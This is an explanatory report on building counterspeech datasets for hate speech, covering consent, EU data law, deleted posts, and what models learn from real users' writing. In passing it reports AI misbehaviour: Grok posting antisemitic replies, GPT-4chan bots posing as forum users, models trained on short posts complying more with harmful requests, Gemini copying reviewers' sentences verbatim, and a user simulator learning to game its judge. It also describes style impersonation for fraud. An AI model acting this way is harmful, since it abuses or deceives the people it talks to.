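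Other users are more relaxed, as long as nobody can identify them. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* quotes one focus group member as saying, "As long as it's de-identified, that's all I really care about." Another participant thought researchers probably needed no permission for statistical analysis if they did not quote the post directly. A crawled generation dataset consists of direct quotations, so it does not meet that condition. The identification experiments also make it hard for a builder to promise anonymity.

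These studies asked about research in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think about training a text generator. Users who object to researchers reading their tweets would probably be no happier about a program learning to write like them, but some might make an exception for a project that fights hate speech.

Researchers disagree about whether consent is necessary. Reagle describes an exchange in which Barbara Sharf argued that researchers should ask people for consent to use their public messages and should not treat silence as agreement. Karen Rodham and Jeff Gavin called this unnecessarily extreme, because people who post in an open forum intend the public to read what they write. That is a good argument for reading and summarising public posts, but a weaker one for copying them into a permanent collection, because people can later delete a post or make their account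 private. Ayers and colleagues make this point about journal articles, which stay in print whatever a quoted tweet's author does later.

Researchers rarely ask for consent. Only one of the 112 articles that Ayers and colleagues examined reported consent to disclose identifying information. Ethics review also provided little supervision. Only 45 articles mentioned it, and 26 of those reported that their project was exempt.

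Consent is also much easier to ask for when experts write the corpus, because the project can be explained to all of them before they start. Builders of a crawled corpus would have to contact thousands of strangers, including people who had posted hate speech and would have little reason to help.

### What European data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person counts as identifiable depends partly on how much time and money identifying them would take with available technology. A post without its username is therefore still personal data if an ordinary search leads to its author. As agents make identification easier, more text that once seemed anonymous falls under the law.

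The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Their test for anonymity is whether someone could single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about a person from it, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), from Iceland's Data Protection Authority. The Maltese regulator's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) notes that the guidelines also take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court accepted that data with coded identities can be personal for an organisation that can decode them but not for one that cannot. This distinction is unlikely to help someone who publishes verbatim posts, since any reader can search for the text online.

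**Legal basis.** Anyone who collects personal data needs one of the legal grounds listed in the GDPR. For a crawled dataset, the realistic grounds are consent and legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the collector must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and judge that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover how this applies to AI. The law firm Slaughter and May concludes from the draft that legitimate interests is the most likely basis for scraping and that consent is effectively ruled out. A research group cannot avoid these duties by downloading someone else's collection, because the guidelines also cover the reuse of scraped datasets (Sidley, *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*, 2026).

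Builders of counterspeech datasets could find it harder to meet the requirement of a genuine need if a model trained on invented pairs works as well as one trained on real posts. The argument for crawling is stronger if invented pairs make the model noticeably worse.

The GDPR forbids processing data that reveals details such as someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and information that people have clearly made public themselves. Hate speech collections contain a lot of such data. A hateful post about migrants may reveal its author's politics, and a reply that begins "As a gay man" reveals its author's sexuality. The second author has arguably made that fact public, but the exception for information people publish themselves does not cover a hateful post that reveals somebody else's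 religion or sexuality.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EDPB's draft does not treat collecting sensitive data by accident while scraping as automatically unlawful, provided that the developer has concrete safeguards in place before, during and after training. The builder of a hate speech dataset may find it difficult to use this argument, because a crawler that searches for messages about religion, ethnicity or sexuality does not collect such data by accident.

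The GDPR gives scientific researchers more freedom. Those who apply suitable safeguards may reuse data that was collected for another purpose. They need not inform each person individually if this would take disproportionate effort. Companies also build datasets, so it matters what counts as research. In April 2026 the EDPB issued draft guidance, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has since discussed a definition based on principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest, systematic method and verifiable results. A university team that studies counterspeech would probably meet this definition, but a company that downloads the team's dataset to build a product might not, even though it would hold the same posts.

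People can object when their data is used on grounds of legitimate interests, and they can ask for its deletion in several situations, including after a successful objection. Researchers can refuse if deletion would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. More basically, people can't ask for deletion unless they know they are in the dataset.

Training a model on the data does not necessarily end these duties. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in its training set or obtain it through ordinary queries. Developers therefore need evidence from tests like the extraction experiments described earlier. The EDPB also warned that unlawful training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful.

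### The proposed change for AI training

EU legislators may soon relax some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would state in the GDPR that legitimate interests can justify AI development. Member states first opposed this clause, and their compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected it, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

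They had changed their minds by 21 October, when the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position that includes a version of the clause. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies could rely on legitimate interests both to develop and to operate AI systems, and people would keep a right to object. Training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

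The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But a separate article would treat data with coded identities as non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes.

The campaign group noyb, a critic of the AI clause, argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including decades-old social media posts by people who have never used an AI product. KIberblick, a more neutral observer, thinks developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal ground the clause refers to requires it. If noyb is right, crawling posts for a generation dataset would become much easier to justify, but on KIberblick's reading the clause would mainly settle a disputed point, since many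 developers already rely on legitimate interests.

None of this is law yet, so the existing GDPR still applies. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, which it expects to do in February 2027. Even the Council's version would not clearly cover a dataset whose builders had deliberately searched for sensitive posts.

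### Deleted posts and stable datasets

Someone who deletes a post may be withdrawing their agreement to its use, or may only regret a typing error. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* raises the first possibility and suggests that researchers check before publication whether each quoted post still exists. That is feasible for an article with ten quotations, but it does not help with posts that people delete after publication. *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* points out that Twitter's terms also required developers who collected posts to honour users' later changes, including deletions.

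If a crawled dataset contains only the identification numbers of posts, anyone using it must download the current text from the platform, so they can't retrieve posts that have been deleted. But this does nothing to hide who wrote the remaining posts, because each number leads to a post and its account without a search.

It also shrinks the dataset. The Twitter collection that lost more than 60% of its pairs originally had 1,290, according to Bonaldi and colleagues, so fewer than about 516 were left.

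Pairs disappear faster than single posts because a pair is useful only while both halves exist. If each post survives with probability q, independently of the other, then a pair survives with probability q². If 40% of pairs survive, q is √0.4, or about 0.63, so losing only about 37% of the posts is enough to lose 60% of the pairs. At the same rate, only 0.63⁶, or about 6%, of six-post dialogues would remain complete.

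The most extreme examples are probably the first to disappear, because platforms remove hateful posts and suspend the accounts that write them. A team that downloads the collection two years after another team will train its model on a smaller and perhaps milder set of messages, and neither team can properly check the other's results. Researchers still use the method. Bonaldi and colleagues name two counterspeech datasets, from 2022 and 2023, that contain only post numbers.

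Publishing the full text prevents decay, but it overrides authors' decisions to delete what they wrote. The dataset keeps a sentence after its author deletes it, and downloaded copies remain on other people's computers even if the builder later removes the sentence. Reagle found that users and researchers often misunderstand what deletion achieves, since other sites may already have archived a post. A builder can issue a corrected version and ask everyone to discard the old one, but this will not remove the post from a model already trained on it.

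## What does a model pick up from the way real users write?

A model trained on real posts can copy how people write even if it never reveals a fact about any of them. It can pick up a group's habits, such as the insults common on a forum, or one person's style.

A model learns an insulting tone more easily than a phone number, because the tone is a general pattern, while the number follows no pattern and has to be memorized digit by digit. Suppose half the replies in a dataset open with an insult. If the model assigns probability p to an insult at that point, its average penalty is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). The penalty is 1.20 at p = 0.1 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards insulting people about as often as the dataset does. Deleting names, or all the posts of any one user, hardly changes how often the dataset contains insults.

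### How hostile real replies are

The 2020 comparison by Tekiroğlu and colleagues suggests what a counterspeech model would learn from each kind of dataset. The table shows how they sorted 100 random replies from each, and the last row gives the repetition rates.

| Type of reply | Crawled | Crowdsourced | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only denounces the message | 16 | 76 | 10 |
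| Denounces it and adds something else | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Other, mostly arguments | 34 | 14 | 81 |
| Repetition rate | 3.16 | 4.83 | 2.72 |

The Twitter users were the only abusive group, and one of their hostile replies told the other person to go and hang himself. But they also offered arguments other than denunciation more than twice as often as the crowd workers did. A typical denouncing reply objects to a slur and asks the writer not to use it again. The crowd workers' few other arguments were nearly all simple, such as "All religions deserve tolerance", whereas one of the experts answered a message about Muslims with figures on who commits sexual assaults.

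The samples are small. With 50 hostile replies out of 100, the true share in the crawled dataset could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and a count of zero could mean a true rate of up to about 3%. The differences between the datasets are too large for these margins to explain. A more serious limitation is that a single dataset represents each method. The crawled replies all answered tweets that said "I hate" followed by the name of a group, and a different search might have found politer replies.

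Hostile replies also make poor counterspeech. According to the survey by Bonaldi and colleagues, they can backfire, discourage others from joining in and annoy even the communities they are meant to defend. They are hard to filter out automatically because hateful messages and the replies to them often use similar language. One team that crawled replies from Reddit removed the offensive wording by hand.

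Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the crowdsourced and expert replies but not on the crawled ones, so they did not show directly that a model would learn the hostility. The model trained on crowdsourced replies produced text with a repetition rate of 5.89, compared with 3.23 for the one trained on expert replies. Both models were somewhat more repetitive than the people they learned from, and they reproduced the difference between the crowd workers and the experts.

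### GPT-4chan and Grok

The best-known attempt to train a model on hostile users' posts is GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning expert with a YouTube channel, took 134.5 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan (Mellor, 2022, in Fortune). He used them to fine-tune GPT-J, an open base model, and then let the new model post on the same board. The bots wrote 15,000 posts in a day, and users took several days to realise what was happening, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, later removed GPT-4chan.

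Kilcher said the model captured the board's "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information". Yet it slightly outperformed other models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, according to the online magazine The Gradient. A developer who checks only standard test scores could therefore miss what a model has learned from hostile users. The episode shows that a model can absorb a forum's manner, but because it was a stunt without a control group, it does not show how much hostile text this takes.

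On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later and said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

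Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions that xAI held responsible. One was to reply "just like a human", and another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." On this account, users' posts caused the harm when Grok read them to answer, not during training. The mechanism is similar, because a language model predicts each word from the preceding text. A hostile thread makes a hostile continuation more probable, and the instructions called for Grok to match the thread's tone.

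xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes. The company said it had run experiments to find the lines at fault, but it also had an interest in a cause that it could delete. Instructions can only bring out language that a model is able to produce. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised by the posts, since chatbots first learn from unfiltered online text, he said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Grok's training data includes posts from X, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, but xAI's explanation leaves open how much they contributed. The incident is strong evidence that a chatbot told to match its users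 will sometimes match the worst of them, and weak evidence about training.

### Training a finished model on social media posts

A controlled experiment is more informative about the effect of training itself. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four instruction-following models on posts from X. One set of posts was short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Every model then received the same brief training in following instructions.

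The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with different mixtures. The middle column is the percentage of school science questions that the model answered correctly when it reasoned step by step. The last column is a score from 0 to 100 for how readily it complied with harmful requests.

| Share of short, popular posts | Science questions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 61.4 |
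| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 88.8 |

Reasoning declined gradually, mostly because the model skipped steps or answered without thinking, but compliance with harmful requests jumped somewhere between 20% and 50%. The control posts also did some harm. In a second comparison, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality, and training on even the better ones raised the score for harmful requests from 61.4 to 83.8. Some of the damage therefore comes from further training on such posts, whatever their quality.

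Xing and colleagues selected posts by length and popularity, not hostility, so the model did not simply learn to be abusive from abusive examples. When they separated the two criteria, short posts raised the score for harmful requests by 28.6 points relative to long ones, while popular posts raised it by only 6.4 relative to ignored ones. For reasoning, popularity mattered more. The effect of length complicates the case for expert-written corpora, because experts' replies are short too. The researchers did not test invented text, but if brevity is part of the problem, having experts write the examples would not solve it.

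The damage was also hard to undo. After ten times as much instruction training, which amounted to 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts, the worst-affected model still lagged about 17 points behind the original on both measures.

An earlier study, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), found something similar for toxic text in a base model's training data. Samuel Gehman and colleagues trained models further on cleaner text. The models then produced toxic language less often without a prompt, but some prompts could still produce it. This limits what an expert-written corpus can achieve, because a model fine-tuned on civil replies may keep the abusive language it learned from web pages.

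### When toxic text makes a model easier to clean

However, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that a moderate amount of toxic text in the training data can help if the developer later takes steps to reduce the model's toxicity. They trained small models from scratch on a constant amount of filtered web text, adding between 0% and 25% text from 4chan.

Their main treatment was steering. The researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that distinguishes toxic from harmless text. Then they shift the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100, with these results on one of their two sets of prompts:

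| Training data | Untreated | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| Web text with 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The researchers argue that a model trained on few toxic examples does not represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so suppressing it disturbs unrelated abilities. More examples give the model a more distinct concept of toxicity, which is easier to suppress. They supported this by showing that simple classifiers could recognise toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan text than from those of one trained without it.

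Strong steering produced the most dramatic figure, 2.6, but it also raised that model's average penalty on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, making it noticeably worse at predicting language. Weak steering gave a more convincing result. It brought the 4chan model down to 16.3 with a penalty of only 2.65, better on both measures than the clean model under strong steering (19.8 and 2.88). The benefit was greatest with about 10% 4chan data and shrank with more.

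The experiment by Li and colleagues does not show that a counterspeech dataset should include hostile replies. Its toxic text, from 4chan, was a small part of a very broad collection, and the model was later treated to reduce toxicity. Without that treatment, it was more toxic than the model trained without 4chan text. Fine-tuning examples show a model what it should produce, and fine-tuning is often the last stage before people use the model. Half of the examples in the crawled dataset were hostile, and a team that fine-tuned on them and stopped there would be skipping the treatment.

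A developer could also steer a model after fine-tuning, but this experiment did not test whether hostile examples would help at that stage. Xing and colleagues' experiment suggests that general instruction training is not enough to repair a finished model, although they did not try a method designed to reduce toxicity.

### How a model imitates one person

The simplest way to make a model imitate someone is to put samples of their writing in the prompt and ask for more in the same style. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but having the samples in the context makes similar wording more probable.

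Fine-tuning on one person's texts changes the model's parameters. To avoid storing a full copy of the model for each person, developers can train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses a separate adapter for each user to rewrite AI-edited text in that user's style. Developers can also train one model on many people's conversations, so that it learns to continue any history it is given in that person's style.

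To measure likeness, researchers often use authorship verification, which forensic linguists developed to decide whether two texts have the same author. In one common version, a program converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its style. For two such lists a and b, the cosine distance is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated this measure on Amazon reviews. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the person's real reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated the two groups.

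Other studies use human judges. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges saw an original passage with two imitations, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the imitation closer to the original. Human judges and programs can disagree, since a program may detect punctuation habits that most readers miss. Neither kind of test measures whether a text sounds human, which it can do without sounding like anyone in particular.

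### Ordinary people and famous authors

Several studies have found that models imitate ordinary people badly when given only a few samples of their writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on more than 400 writers. They gave each model a summary of a real text and five other samples by its author, and asked it to write the text in that author's style. They then used a verification program to classify whether the new text and the real one had the same author. The table shows how often GPT-4o's texts were classified as having the same author as the real ones, with and without the samples.

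| Kind of text | Five samples | No samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Emails | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Reddit posts | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| Blogs | 19.4% | 8.2% |

The last column shows that the high scores for news and email are mostly not due to imitation. GPT-4o reached 93% on news without seeing any samples of the author's writing, so the program was probably responding to the subject matter. The samples added between 2 and 11 points, and raising their number from two to ten made little difference.

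Gupta and Ishihara avoided this problem by asking for a review of a different kind of product. They tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers, giving each model three of each person's reviews (about 2,100 words). GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never imitated a reviewer successfully, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 1.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%. These rates are low, especially since the researchers had picked the reviewers with the most consistent styles, who were generally easier to imitate.

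Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples. When the researchers compared each person's own reviews with one another, they found only 58 such matches. Forbidding copying in the prompt reduced Gemini's count only to 690. Such copying is a privacy problem because a reader can search for a copied sentence and find the account it came from.

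In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in other people's styles, but the imitations did not get past established verification methods. Some methods rejected them even more reliably than real texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than people's. But both this study and the one on Amazon reviews tested simple prompts. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded in up to 78% of cases.

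Fine-tuning on a single author works much better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers then chose the passage closer to the author's style without knowing its source. When the models worked from prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human imitations, choosing the AI passage about 29% of the time (odds ratio 0.16).

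The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The odds ratio rose to 8.16, and the experts now chose the AI passage about 74% of the time. General readers chose it about 80% of the time. A leading AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

At the price the researchers paid, $81 covers training on about 3 million tokens, and few people have posted that much, so the result does not show that anyone can do the same to a forum user for that sum. Smaller amounts of text might be enough, though, because authors with less text were no harder to imitate within the range tested. The study also compared the AI with human imitators, not with the authors themselves.

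*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test for ordinary users. The researchers first fine-tuned a single 8-billion-parameter model on real replies from many people. The model then wrote new replies, and a second model compared each one with what the user had really written and scored how likely it was to pass as real. Training rewarded the replies that passed. The researchers capped the reward because early versions learned to seem more human to the judging model than the real users did.

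They tested the trained model on people whose texts were not in the training data. Human judges read some of a person's earlier messages, then guessed which of two replies was real and which was generated. The judges mistook the generated reply for the real one 57% of the time for conversations with chatbots and 50% of the time for Reddit discussions. With only the initial fine-tuning, the figures were 49% and 41%. The judges were strangers who had read only a few messages, so they were easier to fool than a friend would be, and the researchers warn that the Reddit comparisons were hard to judge. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn from many people's writing how to imitate someone new.

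### Impersonation

Criminals imitated other people's writing long before language models existed. Zeng and Nini describe several murders in which the killer wrote messages as the victim. The killers of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005 each texted the victim's family from her phone. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists found that he used them in different grammatical positions.

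All of these killers did the imitating themselves. There is more evidence that language models can imitate people than that criminals have used them to do it. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in 2023 that criminals could use the models to imitate particular people in fraud and phishing (messages that trick someone into handing over money or passwords). Gupta and Ishihara describe how a fraudster could write to an employee in a manager's style, or how someone could publish offensive statements in a victim's style to get the victim blamed.

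Models fail authorship tests, which gives these victims only limited protection. Debbie Starbuck's relatives did not run such a test until they had reason to be suspicious, and most people never test the messages they receive. But style was only part of the deception in these murders. The messages also came from the victim's own phone or in the victim's name, and a fraudster who could imitate someone's style perfectly would still need a believable account to write from.

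A model trained on text from many users mainly learns what those users have in common, such as hostility or a habit of merely denouncing. This training can also help a bot pass as a member of the group, as GPT-4chan did. If the dataset has only one or two short replies per person and does not record who wrote them, the model has very little to help it imitate any one person. Someone who wants to impersonate a named person needs that person's texts, and can often copy them from a public account without a research dataset.

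An expert-written corpus therefore does more to keep users' hostility out of the fine-tuning data than to prevent impersonation. A crawled dataset adds to the danger of impersonation mainly if it groups posts by author, because an impersonator can then find ready-made samples of a person's writing even after that person has deleted the originals. Grouping text by author would also expose experts. In the dataset that Tekiroğlu and colleagues examined, NGO workers had written an average of about 40 pairs each. If such a dataset labelled every pair with its writer, an impersonator could find more text by one NGO worker than a crawled dataset contains by most Twitter users.

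## How do experts write a corpus from scratch?

If a dataset builder copies nothing from online platforms, someone has to invent both the messages and the replies. For *CONAN*, Chung and colleagues gave this job to operators, people whom NGOs train to answer hate speech. The operators came from Stop Hate UK, the Collectif contre l'islamophobie en France and the Italian section of Amnesty International. They wrote in English, French and Italian, and all the hateful messages were about Muslims.

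### Writing the pairs

For each language, two NGO trainers first wrote the hateful half, about 50 short anti-Muslim statements in their native language. They tried to give equal coverage to the usual accusations, such as terrorism, crime and the oppression of women.

The researchers then prepared two online forms in each language, one where operators replied to the trainers' statements and one where they wrote a hateful message of their own and answered it. Operators could write up to five replies to each message. Both forms asked for the operator's age, gender and education, but kept the answers anonymous.

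Each NGO held three writing sessions on different days. Usually about 20 operators gathered at its premises, listened to a short introduction from a trainer and wrote for about three hours. A pilot session had shown that operators became too tired to write good replies after that.

The three NGOs had very similar guidelines. Operators were to avoid abuse, consider the effect a reply might have, ask for clarification where necessary and use credible evidence. They could use sarcasm and humour only if they were good at them, since both can antagonise people. One operator answered the statement "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist" with "Every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor, philanthropist".

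The researchers added their own instruction to follow intuition and not think too long. They wanted many varied replies, because a few perfect ones would not give a model enough to learn from. The expert-written replies in *CONAN* are therefore closer to a trained person's quick answers than to carefully researched ones. NGO trainers later checked the paraphrases and translations, but Chung and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the facts in the original replies.

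Three people without NGO training then worked on the pairs for about 200 hours. They paraphrased every hateful message twice, translated the French and Italian pairs into English, and labelled the messages by topic and the replies by type. Two people labelled each text independently, then settled their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.92 for the topics of the hateful messages but only 0.55 for the types of reply. The hateful messages were easy to sort because the trainers had made each one express a single familiar accusation, but more than half of the replies needed two labels, for example when a reply combined a fact with a question.

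### What the effort produced

At least 111 operators took part in nine three-hour sessions of about 20 people each. That comes to roughly 540 hours of expert time, consistent with the researchers' figure of more than 500. The operators produced 4,078 pairs, or between seven and eight each per hour.

| | English | French | Italian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different hateful messages | 136 | 50 | 62 | 248 |
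| Original pairs | 1,288 | 1,719 | 1,071 | 4,078 |
| Pairs added by paraphrasing | 2,576 | 3,438 | 2,142 | 8,156 |
| Pairs added by translation | 2,790 | – | – | 2,790 |
| All pairs | 6,654 | 5,157 | 3,213 | 15,024 |

Paraphrasing added many pairs with little writing. Two paraphrases of each of the 248 hateful messages required only 496 new sentences. The researchers paired every paraphrase with all the replies to the original message, producing 8,156 new pairs. French messages had an average of 34 replies, so each paraphrase of one added about 34 pairs.

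These extra pairs repeat the original replies word for word, so each reply appears three times in the expanded dataset, which makes memorisation more likely. The English part also contains 2,790 replies that French and Italian operators wrote and a non-expert translated, so the experts chose the arguments but not the English wording.

The researchers tested whether the replies still fitted the paraphrased messages. Judges found a clear connection in 85% of cases for original pairs, 74% for paraphrased pairs and 4% for randomly matched pairs. The judges saw only 20 original pairs, so the gap between 85% and 74% could be partly chance, but the paraphrased pairs were clearly far better than the random ones.

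Paraphrases also helped a simple program that searched *CONAN* for replies to 100 real hateful tweets. The share of replies that judges agreed were very relevant rose from 18% to 27%.

### What the design protects

The operators typed their replies into a form, so there is no original post or linked account for a search engine to find. This also protects members of the public who answer hate speech, because the dataset contains none of their replies.

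The dataset does not deliberately quote anyone, because its hateful messages are invented. It may still quote someone by accident, since trainers who read hateful posts for their work probably remember some of the wording. This hardly matters for a statement as common as the one about potential terrorists, because a search would lead to many unrelated accounts. A long message that a trainer remembered from one post would be riskier. The English hateful messages average 22 words, which is long enough to search for, and Chung and colleagues do not report checking them against real posts.

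The operators wrote the text for the dataset, so the researchers could publish all of it, and no pairs disappear when users delete their posts.

Later use of a corpus can weaken the protection of operators' accounts. *Empowering NGOs in countering online hate messages* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool tested with 112 operators in three countries. When an operator enters a hateful post, the tool searches the *CONAN* pairs and suggests four replies. The operator can edit a suggestion or copy it unchanged to a social network. The researchers chose search over a text generator because they wanted to be certain that the replies were grammatical and sensible. The tool significantly reduced the time operators needed.

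However, if an operator posts a *CONAN* reply unchanged, anyone with the public dataset can search for that sentence and may find the operator's account. A hateful user could also look up a reply they received and find it in the dataset. A match would not prove that an NGO ran the account, because anyone can download *CONAN* and use its replies, but someone who wants to harass an opponent may not need proof. The 2021 paper reports no such case. Operators can reduce the risk by rewording the suggestions, although this takes some of the time the tool saves.

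### The experts are real people too

A model trained on *CONAN* still learns from real people's writing. The operators knew what their replies were for, but that does not make the replies fully anonymous.

Imitation is probably a small risk. The replies contain about 74,500 words, or roughly 670 per operator. In the experiment on Amazon reviewers described earlier, most models imitated people badly even with about 2,100 words by each person. An impersonator would also need to know which replies came from the same operator. Chung and colleagues evidently had this information, since they selected pairs by four men and four women for their test of gender preferences, but a public version of the dataset does not need to include it.

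The personal details that accompany the replies are more revealing. *CONAN* includes the writers' age group, gender and education, and the paper's acknowledgements name the three NGOs. People over 60 wrote 3% of the French replies, or about 52. The average operator across all three languages wrote 37, so this group may have been a single person. The French operators fell into five age groups, six levels of education and two genders, which allows 60 combinations. If a third of the 111 operators wrote in French, there were more combinations than people, and some operators probably had a combination that no one else shared.

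A colleague who attended the session could use these details to work out who wrote a reply. An outsider would first need to know who worked for the NGO, and would then learn only how someone had answered an invented message, which is far less harmful than finding that person's account. The details are useful for research on adapting counterspeech to its author and audience, but a builder who does not plan such research can protect the writers better by leaving the details out.

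Projects can vary in how thoroughly they obtain the experts' consent. Chung and colleagues describe a briefing and anonymous forms, but not a consent form or a way to withdraw. The operators also wrote in a group at their own organisation, where some may have found it awkward to refuse.

Anonymity and the right to withdraw can conflict. Keeping no record of who wrote which reply prevents theft of that information, but it also prevents the builder from finding and deleting the replies of a writer who withdraws. The builder can keep a private record until publication and then destroy it, since withdrawal is of limited use once other people have copies of the corpus.

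Writing hate speech is also emotionally hard on the experts. Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues hoped their tool would ease the burden of dealing with hateful content for hours. Operators who used the second *CONAN* form had to write such content themselves.

### Role-played bullying and mock consultations

Researchers in other fields also stage conversations they cannot easily collect. In 2018 Rachele Sprugnoli and colleagues had Italian teenagers act out cyberbullying on WhatsApp. Real chats of this kind are private and involve children, so collecting them raises serious ethical problems. Chung and colleagues also mention wanting to avoid the data loss that occurs when a dataset lists only post numbers.

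Each participant played the victim, the bully or a supporter of either, so several people could gang up on one, as happens in real bullying. Each chat started from one of four scenarios that could plausibly lead to harassment among pupils. The participants wrote in their own slang on an app they might use with friends.

The teenagers were experts in how people their age talk, but they knew that the conflict was invented and that researchers would read their chats. Critics of scripted role-play say that it doesn't sound like real conversation and that its builders have seldom tested whether it is socially plausible. Other researchers have still used an English version of the Italian chats as the authentic standard for judging machine-written bullying. This may be reasonable when no real chats are available, but it compares one simulation with another.

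Role-play also exposes participants to some of what it simulates. A teenager playing the victim receives messages from classmates who have been told to be cruel, whereas an NGO operator replies to an insult aimed at Muslims in general. The dataset contains no record of real bullying, but the organisers need to look after the participants during and after the session.

*PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) is a public collection of 57 recorded mock doctors' consultations, made for testing speech recognition and automatic note-writing. Privacy was an explicit reason for staging them. Releasing real consultations usually means obtaining patients' consent or removing identifying details, and those details are especially difficult to remove from audio. The researchers, most of whom worked for the British online health company Babylon, called the mock consultations a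 "pragmatic alternative".

One team employed seven clinicians and 57 actors to record 57 mock online appointments. Each actor studied a card with an invented patient's age, family history, symptoms and medication. One card described a 23-year-old woman who had had lower abdominal pain for two days, felt hot and sweaty, and had some blood in her urine. The clinicians had experience of online appointments and behaved as they normally would, keeping to about ten minutes and writing a note afterwards. The clinicians used laptops, while the actors used mobile phones in a noisy office. The recordings took five days to make and last about eight and a half hours in total.

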